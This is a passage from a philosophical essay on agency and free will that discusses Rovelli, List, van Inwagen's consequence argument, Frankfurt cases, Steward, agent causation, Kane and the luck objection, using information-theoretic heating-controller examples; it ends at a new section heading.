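*Coarse-graining* replaces exact states with broader ones. Suppose the heater comes on below 18 degrees and a logbook records the temperature to the nearest degree. The entry "18" covers everything from 17.5 to 18.5 degrees. If all exact temperatures in that range are equally likely, the entry leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the heater is on. With the threshold at 17.75 degrees it leaves 0.81 bits, and with the threshold at a boundary between two entries it leaves none. The divisions are part of the description, but given those divisions, whether one entry can lead to several others is a fact about the world. Coarse-graining supplies only these alternatives and doesn't show that the heater affects later temperatures. A correlation between the two in the logbook could come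 from the exact temperature, which affects both, and ruling that out requires an intervention that switches the heater on or off independently of the temperature.

An informational definition can therefore get its figures from interventions, even if everything in the world is determined. This does not settle whether such counterfactual alternatives are enough for agency. Two accounts based on coarse-graining try to provide something stronger, an open future.

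### Rovelli's branching histories

The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that to describe something as an agent is to leave out some of the physical links that lead to its behaviour. A gas warms when something compresses it, and for the gas it makes no difference whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. Someone who studies the gas can ignore the causes of the push. Rovelli distinguishes five kinds of agent by what the description leaves out or what laws the system follows:

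- An *external* agent is any system when we disregard the reasons for its behaviour, such as a meteorite that hits the Moon.
- An *internal* agent has complex internal dynamics that we could reconstruct, such as a computer that controls a door.
- A *random* agent has genuinely probabilistic dynamics.
- An *independent* agent has internal dynamics too complex for us to reconstruct, such as a man who decides whether to open the door.
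- A *supernatural* agent obeys neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws. Rovelli sets this kind aside because it would contradict our current understanding of the world.

He is mainly interested in independent agents. Suppose one chooses among *N* options between times t₁ and t₂. Let Q₁(t), …, Q_N(t) be the possible histories of the world, described only by large-scale variables. These histories are identical before t₁ and differ after t₂, so large-scale history branches. Each branch covers a vast number of exact histories, and each of those has only one future, so exact history does not branch. Before the choice, exact histories that will end up on different branches look alike on a large scale. Small differences between them then grow into large ones.

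The exact laws work equally well in both directions of time, so they don't explain why the branches open towards the future. Rovelli's explanation, like Jenann Ismael's account of influence, relies on the low entropy of the early universe. He illustrates it with a simple model:

1. A warm body (the agent) at temperature T_a occasionally touches a cooler world at temperature T_w. The world consists of *N* parts, which share out their heat quickly between contacts.
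2. At each contact, the agent loses a small fraction *f* of its temperature. If *C* is its heat capacity, it gives off heat Q = C·f·T_a.
3. The heat goes to one of the *N* parts, which stays warmer than the others for a while. Which part it is amounts to log₂ *N* bits of information.
4. Entropy rises by ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a = C·f·(T_a − T_w)/T_w.

Rovelli then requires the information to be less than the rise in entropy. In ordinary units, with *k* as Boltzmann's constant,

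k ln N < ΔS.

With no difference in temperature, ΔS is zero, and the bound doesn't allow even two options. For a body at 310 kelvin in a room at 293, a choice between two options requires transferring at least 5.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. A resting person gives off about 100 joules a second, enough for about 2 × 10²¹ such choices, so the bound hardly limits human beings. Rovelli argues for the bound on the grounds that the information has to come from somewhere and rising entropy is the only available source. He doesn't derive it from the motion of the particles.

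A warm stone that loses heat to one blade of grass or another would meet the model's conditions for an open future, even though no information in the stone guides where the heat goes. The model therefore explains how there can be alternatives, but not what controls which one occurs.

Rovelli's treatment of internal agents suggests that alternatives and control can conflict. If a chess computer's rules suffice to explain its move, there is no branching at that level and the choice itself produces no entropy. The same is true of the heating controller when it is described by its readings. When the information in a system completely settles what the system does, a description that includes this information contains no alternatives, so if a description does contain them, something else must settle which one occurs. If a definition of agency by the influence of information also required alternatives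 at the same level of description, it would therefore count complete control against a system.

An agent is also independent only relative to what we know. If neuroscientists could reconstruct the workings of Ana's brain, she would become an internal agent, although nothing in her would have changed. Rovelli accepts this dependence because he holds that agency always comes down to ignoring physical links. Influence measured by intervention doesn't depend on ignorance. The heater responds the same way to a changed reading however much anyone knows about the wiring.

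### List's possibilities for agents

The philosopher Christian List (2012) uses a similar structure to defend free will in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. He accepts that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and he rejects two easy ways of reconciling that ability with determinism. The first is to say that a person could have done otherwise if she would have succeeded had she tried, but someone with a deep obsession might be unable to try. The second is to treat the ability as a general disposition, but a pianist who plays a sonata flawlessly at home still has that disposition when he freezes at an audition, though he can't play it then. List therefore insists that doing otherwise must be possible, and asks what "possible" means.

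List's model has a physical level and an agent level. A history assigns a state to every moment, and under determinism, any two possible physical histories that agree up to some moment also agree forever after. A mapping σ takes each exact physical state to a state of the agent and her surroundings, described as a psychologist would describe them, and many physical states can map to the same agent-level state. Suppose two physical histories, *g* and *h*, both have Ana sitting in a cold room and wondering what to do. In *g* she strikes a match, and in *h* she puts on a coat. The two histories differ physically at every moment, so neither branches. But if σ gives them the same agent-level states until she moves, her agent-level history does branch, and both actions are possible for her in List's sense.

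List rejects the inference that if only one future is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent. One of his reasons comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in the 1970s that "can" always means "can in view of" something. We can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of our finances. List thinks that when we say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world.

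List also relies on scientific theories of human behaviour. Decision theory assigns people sets of options, and adding an option that nobody takes can change what the theory predicts they will do. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List makes what he calls an indispensability argument, which holds that we should accept as real whatever our best theories of a subject require. Science could therefore refute his view. If psychologists found deterministic laws of human choice, people would lack free will in his sense.

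List's view faces the same conflict as Rovelli's. If striking the match and putting on the coat both fit Ana's agent-level state, the one she does may seem to be a fluke. Part of List's answer is that a person can be likely to take one option, for example because she prefers it, while another remains possible. Considerable influence and real branching can indeed exist together, since a controller that responds wrongly one time in ten still shares 0.53 bits with its readings. But the controller's remaining alternative is then a failure to respond to the reading. The counterpart in Ana would be acting against her own preference, which List's favoured theories allow but which is an odd thing for her freedom to depend on.

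Critics have attacked List's separation of levels. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he takes List to share, and concludes that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level. *No Easy Compatibilism* examines the views of List, Ned Markosian and Scott Sehon and finds all three unsuccessful. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, defends compatibilism by arguing that what counts as "possible" depends on context, but calls List's version of this idea questionable.

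Beni builds on List in a way that suits an informational definition better. He treats alternatives as the actions a system generates and evaluates while it decides, which requires no gap between psychology and physics. Ana's brain represents both the match and the coat, compares them, and produces one movement. A deterministic machine could do the same. The heating controller doesn't do this, because it never represents an output it doesn't produce. These alternatives are real states inside the system, but they show only that Ana considered the coat. An incompatibilist wants to know whether she could have taken it.

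### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, argues that she could not. He imagines a judge who can save a condemned man by raising his hand at a certain time, T. The judge thinks the case over calmly, under no pressure and free from drugs or hypnosis, and keeps his hand down. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, *P* a complete description of it at T, and *L* all the laws of physics. The argument runs as follows:

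1. If determinism is true, P₀ and *L* together entail *P*.
2. A raised hand at T would have made *P* false.
3. So if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have made *P* false.
4. If he could have made *P* false, and P₀ and *L* entail it, he could have made the combination of P₀ and *L* false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made *L* false.
6. He could not have made *L* false.
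7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of determinism, and premise 2 holds because a complete description of the world includes the position of the judge's hand. Premise 3 is that anyone who can raise his hand can bring about something sufficient to make *P* false. Premise 4 follows from logic, since whatever makes a conclusion false also makes any set of statements that entails it false.

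For premise 5, van Inwagen combines the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 with the statement that he never visits Alaska. He can make the combination false only by visiting Alaska, because the Armada's defeat was settled before he was born. For premise 6, he imagines a physicist who could build a machine that accelerates protons to twice the speed of light, but never does. Nothing would ever travel faster than light, yet the statement that nothing does would not be a law, because someone could have falsified it.

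Van Inwagen excludes laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents from *L* and leaves open whether determinism based on such laws would be compatible with free will. List takes almost the opposite view, since he regards psychological determinism, but not physical determinism, as a threat to free will.

A later version of the argument uses a rule called Beta. Under this rule, if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about whether *p* implies *q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that the rule fails. Suppose a fair coin stays in its owner's pocket. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, or that it landed tails, but its owner could have made sure that it landed one way or the other by tossing it. Beta wrongly implies that she had no choice about whether it landed. In *How to Make Beta Better*, Hausmann (2025)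 argues that van Inwagen's revised version, unlike the original, is logically valid, in which case the dispute is about the argument's premises.

In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) argues from only two controversial premises that determinism rules out alternative actions. Both premises concern the possible worlds that might have been actual if someone had done something she was able to do. The first is that all these worlds have our laws of nature, and the second is that each is in exactly the same state as ours at some moment. If our world is deterministic, no other world meets both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything except what she does. The second premise follows from Carl Ginet's principle that our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past. Van Inwagen treats both premises as substantial claims about reality, and does not expect to convert people who reject the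 second.

### Which premise to give up

*David Lewis* gave up the assumption about laws. He thought that if the judge had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before T, when a tiny event that violated our actual laws would have led him to decide differently. Lewis distinguished two senses of "could have made *L* false", and only the strong one would give the judge the powers of van Inwagen's physicist. In the weak sense, the judge could have done something and, if he had, some law would have been false. Lewis accepted this, so he rejected premise 6 on the weak reading. In the strong sense, the judge could have done something that would itself have broken a law or caused something that did. Lewis denied this, so he rejected premise 5 on the strong reading, because raising the judge's hand would contradict P₀ and *L* together without itself breaking a law. Critics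 reply that the judge lacks the ability in question if he can raise his hand only when a small miracle comes first.

Barry Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, thinks that Lewis was on the right track but had a defective account of counterfactuals. He replaces it with one based on statistical mechanics, within a framework he and David Albert call the Mentaculus. On an account of this kind, to work out what would have happened if the judge had raised his hand, we keep the laws and the large-scale past, including the Armada's defeat, and let the exact state of the world vary. P₀ would then have been false in microscopic details that left no trace, so we have to give up premise 5 and the assumption about shared states.

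This fits van Inwagen's definition of determinism, on which the laws and the state of the world at any moment together entail its state at every other moment, earlier or later. Entailment alone therefore can't show that the past is fixed and the future is not. On Ismael's account, the ordered beginning of the universe and present records fix the past only on a large scale. Rovelli cites her for the view that this openness is the source of our sense of being free to decide.

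But if the exact past depends on what the judge does now, he may seem to control it. Swenson argues in *Compatibilism and Control over the Past* that this is a serious challenge for compatibilists in general. One possible reply is that the judge cannot aim at any particular microscopic difference and would never find out which one had occurred. Fischer notes in *van Inwagen on Free Will* that van Inwagen later defined "can render false" in a way that makes premise 5 trivially true and leaves premise 6 as the controversial one. The new definition moves the disagreement without settling it.

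List can accept everything the argument implies about physics. His objection applies most naturally to premise 3, which moves from what the judge could do to the falsity of an exact physical description. If "could" refers to what is possible for an agent, he can deny that it applies to *P* at all. If it refers to what is physically possible, the argument may be sound, but then its conclusion is not about what the judge could do as an agent.

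Incompatibilists answer that a description of a person can allow an alternative that the person cannot take. Two films might be identical for the first hour and then end differently. That hour is compatible with both endings, but the reel in the projector has only one. Similarly, the judge's large-scale state may be compatible with a raised hand even though his exact state is not. Van Inwagen makes the related point that a darts player may be able to make a throw that would hit the board and might hit the bull's-eye, yet be unable to hit the bull's-eye. List acknowledges the difficulty and mentions an amendment under which a person can do something only if it is possible at the agent's level and she would succeed if she tried.

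The incompatibilist is right that coarse-graining alone is not enough for freedom. The logbook entry "18" leaves the heater's next state open, and nobody thinks that this makes the controller free. But even if the judge and a film are equally determined, they differ in a way that matters for agency, because only in the judge does information affect what happens next. If someone had changed his belief about the man's guilt, he might well have raised his hand. Altering a frame in the first hour of the film would not change the ending, because earlier frames do not cause later ones.

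A defender of the informational definition can therefore accept the consequence argument. The argument shows at most that the judge could not have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws, and the definition does not require that he could have. This defence fails if agency itself requires open alternatives, as Helen Steward holds.

### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that even moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Black is ready to make Jones do a certain thing, but Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Suppose, similarly, that a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in the judge that will keep his hand down if he begins to decide to raise it. The judge decides by himself to leave it down, and the device does nothing. He could not have raised his hand, but he seems as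 responsible as he would have been without the device. Since being responsible for an action requires having acted, the case would also show that agency doesn't require alternatives.

Some critics point out that the judge could at least have begun to decide otherwise. Others ask how the device could detect when to step in. If it relies on an earlier sign that determines the decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist won't agree that the judge is responsible. If the sign doesn't determine the decision, the judge could still have decided otherwise after showing the sign. List keeps the alternatives condition and finds free will without it rather "watered-down". He suggests separating what the agent's own state rules out from what the surroundings rule out, and on that view the device restricts the judge from outside.

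The informational definition can't simply adopt Frankfurt's conclusion, because his case is also a counterexample to the definition. A similar case is the heating controller with an added guard circuit that turns the heater on whenever the reading is "warm". When the reading is "cold", the controller turns the heater on as usual and the guard does nothing. The heater is on whichever value an experimenter sets, so the information flow from the reading to the heater is 0 bits. By the same test, the judge's beliefs have no influence on his hand, so the definition wrongly implies that he didn't act.

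The obvious repair is to hold the guard idle, as it actually was, and vary the reading. The heater then comes on at "cold" and stays off at "warm", which gives 1 bit. Theories of causation often treat backup causes this way. But the repair also changes an earlier result. A controller that ran one heater at "cold" and an identical one at "warm" seemed to have no influence on the room's temperature. If we hold the second heater off, as it actually was on a cold night, the reading affects the temperature. To avoid this, we could hold fixed only backups outside the system, such as the guard, and let the system's own outputs vary. The result would then depend on where the system ends, and a surgeon's device inside the judge's skull is not clearly outside him.

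With that restriction, the definition can use Frankfurt's case. It requires that the judge's information produced the outcome by the route it actually took, not that he could have avoided the outcome. The definition still relies on a counterfactual about how the mechanism works with the device idle, but that counterfactual is compatible with determinism. But Frankfurt's case doesn't address the source condition. If determinism is true, the causes that led through the judge's deliberation to his lowered hand were already under way before he was born.

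## Accounts on which choice requires indeterminism

Helen Steward argues that the judge can be the source of what his hand does only if something about its movement is still open when he acts. She says the same of cats, and concludes that a deterministic world would contain no agents. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) calls this position agency incompatibilism. It contradicts the informational definition. Most other libertarians claim only that free choice requires indeterminism. They disagree about whether the agent herself causes such a choice or whether events in her deliberation do.

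*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) recounts that Aristotle and Epicurus already insisted that nothing physically necessitates a truly free action.

### Steward's argument from settling

Steward starts from the way people think about animals. Developmental psychologists have found that infants a few months old already treat some moving things as special, namely those that start their own movements, perceive and want, and control a body of their own. Steward thinks people also assume that no amount of wanting or deciding makes such a thing's movement inevitable. Ana can want a fire, resolve to light one, and go on sitting there. Part of Steward's evidence is that everyone except philosophers finds this kind of weakness of will easy to understand. Ana has what Steward calls a two-way power, to strike the match or not, and by using it she settles what her hand does.

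Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs the argument of Steward's book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. When an agent acts, some matter is up to her, such as whether, when or how her hand moves.
2. If a matter is up to her, she settles it at the time she acts.
3. Nobody can settle at a certain time what something earlier has already settled.
4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settled every matter long before anyone acted.
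5. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody acts.

The argument requires less freedom than it may seem to. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it, and a mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to refrain from running in. Steward accepts that both are acting, and requires only that each could have carried out the action differently in some detail. The cat could have gone round the other side of the bush, and the mother could have used the back door.

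Steward can also accept Frankfurt's case. If the surgeon's device had kept the judge's hand down, the judge would not have been the one keeping it there. So he had the alternative of not performing that action. John Martin Fischer and Derk Pereboom object that an alternative matters only if it bears on praise or blame, which the choice of door does not. Steward replies that without alternatives there is no agent, and so nobody to praise or blame.

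### Does settling require an open future?

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. According to Clarke, Steward seems to mean that an action settles a question at a given time if the action suffices for one answer and nothing before that time suffices for either. Determinism rules out settling in this sense, because something earlier always suffices for one of the answers.

But "settle" has other uses. Suppose four dominoes stand in a row and someone knocks over the first. Steward grants that the fall of the third settles whether the fourth falls, but denies that it settles this *at that time*. Clarke responds with an example of settling something at a particular time. He reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to people who know the subject, and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment, he settles what he believes. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant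 past were already sufficient for him to reach that belief, even though his mind was not made up until then. Clarke sees no contradiction, because these are two ways of settling a question.

Interventions make Clarke's reply somewhat more precise. If we hold the third domino upright, the fourth stays standing. If we change the judge's belief about the man's guilt, the judge raises his hand. In this sense his belief settles the matter even in a deterministic world. But the first domino passes the same test, as does the finger that pushed it. The test identifies links on which the outcome depends, not a beginning. Steward's kind of settling does mark a beginning, the moment when the outcome stops being open. Someone who feels that the judge's act must start with the judge will not feel that interventions replace the beginning that determinism rules out.

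However, beginnings of this kind are common. Steward accepts that an unstable atom settles something when it happens to emit a particle, and the atom isn't an agent. So the difference between the cat and the atom must lie in how the cat controls its body. One can then ask why the cat couldn't control its body in the same way in a deterministic world.

Part of Steward's answer is that the animal, as the top-level system in its own body, directs its parts, and that this doesn't reduce to parts pushing other parts. When she types a paragraph, her fingers, balance, eyesight and knowledge of English have to work together. She argues that listing the physical causes of each would make their working together look like a coincidence, so something at a higher level has to coordinate them. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but it doesn't support indeterminism, because a deterministic system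 could coordinate its parts too. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) similarly accepts her case for top-down control and her case against defining action by mental causes, but rejects her incompatibilism. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks the incompatibilist claim needs a stronger case.

### Two complaints about the method

Critics accuse Steward of begging the question by putting indeterminism into her account of action. She replies that her opponents could equally have begged it by leaving indeterminism out. She argues that neither theory should be the default and that hers fits the psychological evidence better.

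She is right about the burden of proof, but the evidence is weaker than she suggests. It may show that people think an agent could do either of two things in the circumstances, whereas a ball could do only one, but it doesn't show which circumstances they have in mind. An infant watching a cat knows nothing about the exact state of the cat's neurons, and the expectation that the cat might go left or right, given everything visible, is true in many deterministic worlds.

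The other complaint is that determinism is a matter for physicists, and nobody should be able to refute it by observing that cats act. Steward accepts that physics might some day settle whether determinism is true, but denies that *only* physics could settle it. Determinism concerns every fact, including who is prime minister and whether there are hedgehogs on Mars. She says the idea that particles fix all such facts is a metaphysical thesis, which metaphysicians may dispute.

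This answers the charge that she is making claims that only physics can settle. But she adds that if physicists did prove determinism, she would withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic rather than conclude that there had never been any agents. Eagle, reviewing her book, expects that everyone would go on calling animals agents if the constituents of their bodies turned out to obey deterministic laws. He infers that the ordinary concept of an agent was never the one Steward describes. Steward could reply that she is only admitting she might be wrong, as anyone should. Still, anyone who would reject premise 3 rather than deny that agents exist has a reason to doubt premise 3 now.

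### Agents as causes

Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that neither determinism nor chance leaves room for responsibility. A man who fires a gun isn't responsible for the shot if earlier events outside his control caused it, or if nothing did. Chisholm concluded that the man himself caused the shot, and that no event in him did. When a man moves a stone with a stick, one event causes another as the stick pushes the stone, but the chain begins with the man, and nothing makes him begin it.

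C. D. Broad had already raised the main difficulty for this view. The man existed for years before and after the shot, so his existence doesn't explain why the shot came when it did. An event in him, such as his noticing the target, could explain the timing, but then the event looks like the cause. The problem has an exact counterpart in information theory. Ana is the same person whether she lights the fire or puts on a coat, and something that doesn't vary has zero entropy, so it shares no information with what she does. Only her changing states can share any, but Chisholm wanted the cause to be the agent rather than the agent's states.

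Timothy O'Connor's version gives the agent's reasons a larger role. They make some choices more likely than others, but the choice itself is still an exercise of a basic power of the whole person. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) quotes his description of this power as depending on the body's microscopic structure and yet being "ontologically primitive", meaning that it doesn't reduce to the powers of the parts. Because reasons come and go, they can help explain why a choice happens when it does. They also leave less for the agent to explain, because once they have fixed the odds, she contributes only whatever decides between outcomes at those odds.

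Steward avoids a puzzle that affects both versions. If agents cause their actions, one can ask how they do so, and the answer "by acting" starts a regress. On her view, an action is the agent's causing of a movement, not something the agent causes.

Whichever version is right, the idea that things rather than events are causes doesn't by itself conflict with determinism. Clarke points out that the wind causes ripples on a pond, and that the past may well determine that the wind does this. Ned Markosian has defended a compatibilist theory of agent causation. A libertarian therefore needs a separate argument that choice requires indeterminism.

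### Potter and Mitchell's natural agents

Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who work on genetics and neuroscience in Dublin, try to explain agent causation without a primitive power. They see three ways in which an organism can lose the credit for its behaviour: to its surroundings, to some part inside it, or to the particles that make it up. They propose eight criteria that together are meant to block all three:

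1. *Thermodynamic autonomy.* A boundary separates the system from its surroundings and keeps it out of equilibrium with them.
2. *Persistence.* The system lasts over time. Organisms do this by constantly rebuilding themselves.
3. *Endogenous activity.* Some of its activity starts inside it. The brain's response to a task typically adds only 1 or 2 per cent to what the relevant areas were doing already.
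4. *Holistic integration.* Its parts regulate one another so closely that no single part accounts for what it does.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy.* Its exact physical state doesn't fix its next state.
6. *Multiple realisability.* Many exact states amount to the same large-scale pattern, and the pattern makes the difference to what follows.
7. *Historicity.* Evolution and learning explain why a pattern has the effects it has.
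8. *Agent-level normativity.* Things are good or bad for the whole organism and not for its separate parts.

Each criterion is necessary and comes in degrees. Potter and Mitchell regard agent causation as necessary but not sufficient for free will, which they think also involves reasoning about one's own reasons.

A bacterium swimming towards food illustrates the fourth. Textbooks describe a pathway from a receptor on its surface to the flagellum that drives it. But the state of the cell's metabolism constantly alters how that pathway responds, so an experiment that holds metabolism fixed will overestimate the pathway's influence on how the bacterium swims.

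The fifth criterion is the libertarian one. Potter and Mitchell argue that if the exact state of a brain and the laws of physics fixed its next state, the meaning of a pattern of neural activity would have no causal role left. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the next state, which leaves what they call "causal slack". Natural selection and learning then build structures that respond to patterns that matter for survival. For example, a neuron typically fires once enough input arrives within a short period, whatever the exact timing of each signal. It responds to the pattern of input, and it is set up to do so because of what that pattern has meant for the organism or its ancestors.

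Much of this account restates the informational definition in biological terms. Potter and Mitchell say that a receptor passes a signal into the cell without passing any matter or energy. They use Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, and their argument that the pattern matters more than its exact realisation is close to List and Menzies's. Like Kolchinsky and Wolpert, they ground meaning in persistence, but they look to the past rather than to what would happen next. They welcome information-theoretic measures for several of their criteria but deny that any single number could capture agency.

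Unlike the definition, these accounts say that choice requires indeterminism, but their case for this is weak. The argument about patterns works just as well for a deterministic circuit, where any voltage above 2.5 turned on the heater. It is also unclear how meaning could make use of indeterminism. A neuron's structure is part of its exact physical state, so the quantum probabilities already take the structure into account. Meaning could shift those probabilities only if quantum theory were wrong about neurons, and if it doesn't shift them, the outcome is a matter of chance.

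Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, answers that organisation adds constraints without changing any law, much as a computer's hardware and software constrain the flow of electrons. Hardware and software do constrain electrons, but they would do so equally well if the electrons behaved deterministically.

The fifth and sixth criteria are also in tension. Suppose a controller has three sensors, each of which is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, and it follows the majority. The majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, so the information that reaches the heater rises from 0.53 bits with one sensor to 0.82 with three. Ignoring low-level detail gives the pattern control by shutting out low-level chance. A brain that responded perfectly to meaning would therefore block all of the indeterminacy.

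The fifth criterion doesn't help to tell agents from other things, because stones also satisfy it if physics is indeterministic. The heating controller doesn't count as an agent because it doesn't rebuild itself and nothing is good or bad for it. A deterministic world could contain systems that do rebuild themselves and for which things can be good or bad.

### Kane's torn decisions

Robert Kane's account requires indeterminism but no special kind of cause. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that this conflict causes chaotic activity in her brain, which magnifies quantum chance, so that it is undetermined which of her two efforts will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane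 compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table in anger. It may be undetermined whether the glass will break, but if it does, the man can't excuse himself by blaming chance.

Choices like these are rare on Kane's view. They shape a person's character, and later actions that her character determines can still be free because she helped to form it. The definition of agency by influence is compatible with Kane's account of these later actions, and differs from his view only over whether any earlier choice had to be undetermined.

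Potter says there is no evidence that decisions in mammals generally depend on single firings of single neurons, let alone on single quantum events. He thinks every physical quantity in the brain is slightly indefinite, and that chaotic dynamics constantly spread this indefiniteness to larger scales. Chance would then be a normal part of how the brain works, and organisms would have evolved to limit its effects. This account fits the evidence better than Kane's, though it relies on a disputed interpretation of physics.

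### The luck objection

If nothing before a choice fixes it, the choice seems to be a matter of luck. Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, illustrates this objection with a thought experiment. Jane is deciding between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She has good reasons for each, and chooses Hawaii. God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute before the decision and lets it run again, thousands of times. Sometimes she chooses Hawaii and sometimes Colorado, and the proportion of each becomes stable. Van Inwagen thinks that after 726 replays, anyone watching would say that the result of the next one will be due to chance.

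This loss can be measured in heating controllers. The entropy of the heater's behaviour equals the information it carries about the reading plus the uncertainty that remains once the reading is known. The table gives both quantities for several controllers, assuming that "cold" and "warm" readings are equally likely. The controller in the last row always follows its reading but switches at random either immediately or one second later.

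| Controller | Transmitted (bits) | Left open (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows its reading | 1 | 0 |
| Random reversal, 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Random reversal, 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows its reading, random timing | 1 | 1 |

With only two possible outputs, every bit of openness is a bit the reading doesn't control. Dust that obeys deterministic laws could cause the same reversals and the same loss, so the loss comes from noise, not from indeterminism as such. But a reversal that has causes might serve a purpose, whereas one that nothing earlier explains can't be the influence of any earlier reason. For example, if the controller overrode its reading whenever fuel was expensive, the missing 0.47 bits would be the influence of the fuel price, which it also detects.

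Kane denies that this amounts to a loss of control. Indeterminism removes what he calls antecedent determining control, the power to guarantee an outcome before it happens, but he doesn't think free will requires that power. Suppose, for example, that a person has eight courses of action, and her motives at any time leave her torn between two of them. If all eight are equally likely over many occasions, her behaviour has 3 bits of entropy. Her motives account for 2 of those bits and chance for only 1, so her behaviour is far from random. But the third bit is which of the two options she chooses, and her reasons don't determine that. In the same way, the businesswoman's reasons don't explain why she helped *rather than* going to the meeting. Pereboom infers that nothing about the agent settles which decision she makes.

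Steward rejects the picture of deciding behind the luck objection. An article in Philosophy Now describes her reply to Alfred Mele, who has pressed the objection in several forms. In the example, a man considers moving in with someone, finds many reasons in favour and none against, and decides to do it, which seems to involve no luck. Having the power to refuse doesn't mean that he would refuse for no reason on some fraction of replays. This is a good answer for easy decisions, but it corresponds to a reversal rate close to zero, which means that whether he moves in is barely open.

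Potter questions van Inwagen's appeal to stable proportions. Any run of replays will produce some ratio of Hawaii to Colorado, but that ratio need not reflect probabilities fixed before Jane started thinking. Experiments on decision-making suggest that the brain noisily gathers evidence for several options at once until one reaches a threshold, which it can adjust along the way. So Jane has to work out how much sun and mountains matter to her. Her deliberation is therefore more than the spin of a roulette wheel, which is Mele's image for it. But the weighing could also have gone differently from the same start, and whatever made it go one way either was or was not among her reasons, so the objection applies again at that earlier point.

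### Putting the indeterminism somewhere else

A libertarian can reply that the indeterminism could come before the step from reason to action. Daniel Dennett, though a compatibilist, sketched such a view in 1978, and Mele later developed one. Suppose it is undetermined whether the thought of a coat occurs to Ana as she sits in the cold. If it does, she will certainly prefer the coat, and if it doesn't, she will certainly light the fire. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the thought and the action share 1 bit of information. Her action follows without noise from what she has considered, but nothing in the distant past determined it.

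This fully answers the objection about noise. Its weakness is that Ana doesn't control which thoughts occur to her, only what she does with them. She would control that equally well if a deterministic process had made her think of the coat, so the indeterminism here neither reduces her control nor adds to it.

The indeterminism could also affect only the details of the action, as with Steward's cat. In the last row of the table, which describes this case, the controller's output has 2 bits of entropy, one from the reading and one from chance. When an action has more detail than the reasons for it specify, the remaining details can be open without reducing the influence of the reasons. The luck objection has little force here, because it doesn't matter if the cat passed to the left of the bush by luck.

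But for Steward, the animal exercises its power in those details, and they have to be up to the cat in a way that the extra second is not up to the controller. The table can't show this difference, since both cases have a random remainder that no reason explains. If the cat goes left because the grass is quieter there, a reason settles that detail, and to that extent it is no longer open. If the cat goes left for no reason, it is hard to see what makes this the cat's doing except that the movement is part of a stalk the cat controls in other respects, and that control is influence. Douskos (2013), in *Settling and bodily control*, argues on other grounds that Steward's account has much the same structure as the accounts it opposes, and some of the same potential problems.

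### What an undetermined choice would add

Two heater controllers each reverse their response one time in ten. A radioactive source triggers the first controller's reversals, while the second's follow a list of numbers that someone computed years ago and sealed in a box. However often someone sets the readings to "cold" or "warm", both controllers transmit 0.53 bits. They also score the same on every other measure of influence that treats the list as unknown. They differ only given the complete past, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first heater and none about the second.

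Information theory can therefore express the libertarian requirement that H(action | complete past), the entropy of the action given everything that came before, be above zero. This quantity measures how much of the action is left undetermined by all earlier influences, including the agent's own beliefs and desires, so it isn't itself an influence. Entropy above zero would add to Ana's agency by making her action the origin of some feature of the world. People who care about being the source of what they do may reasonably care about that, even though it gives them no more control.

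Observation is unlikely to tell anyone whether they have the kind of choice these accounts require. Nobody can replay the universe, and a second trial with Ana is not a replay because she remembers the first. A long run of unpredictable choices can rule out a particular list of numbers, but not the hypothesis that some such list exists. Physics doesn't settle the question either. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* argues that the universe is not deterministic, but David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is deterministic and, on its usual assumptions, predicts the same results as other versions.

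Evidence against an undetermined choice is easier to imagine. Steward would not change her view if scientists could scan Ana's brain and predict a minute in advance that she would light the fire. But it would seriously threaten Steward's position if they could also predict which hand Ana would use, the angle of the match and the moment it touched the box, and could do this for everyone.

We could detect an agent-cause of the kind Chisholm or O'Connor describes if people's choices departed from the frequencies that physics predicts for their brains. No accepted experiment has found such a departure. If the choices match those frequencies, we could not tell whether Ana determined what she did or it happened by chance, even if we proved that nothing earlier determined it, because she would move the same way in either case.

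## Information that moves a system without its acting

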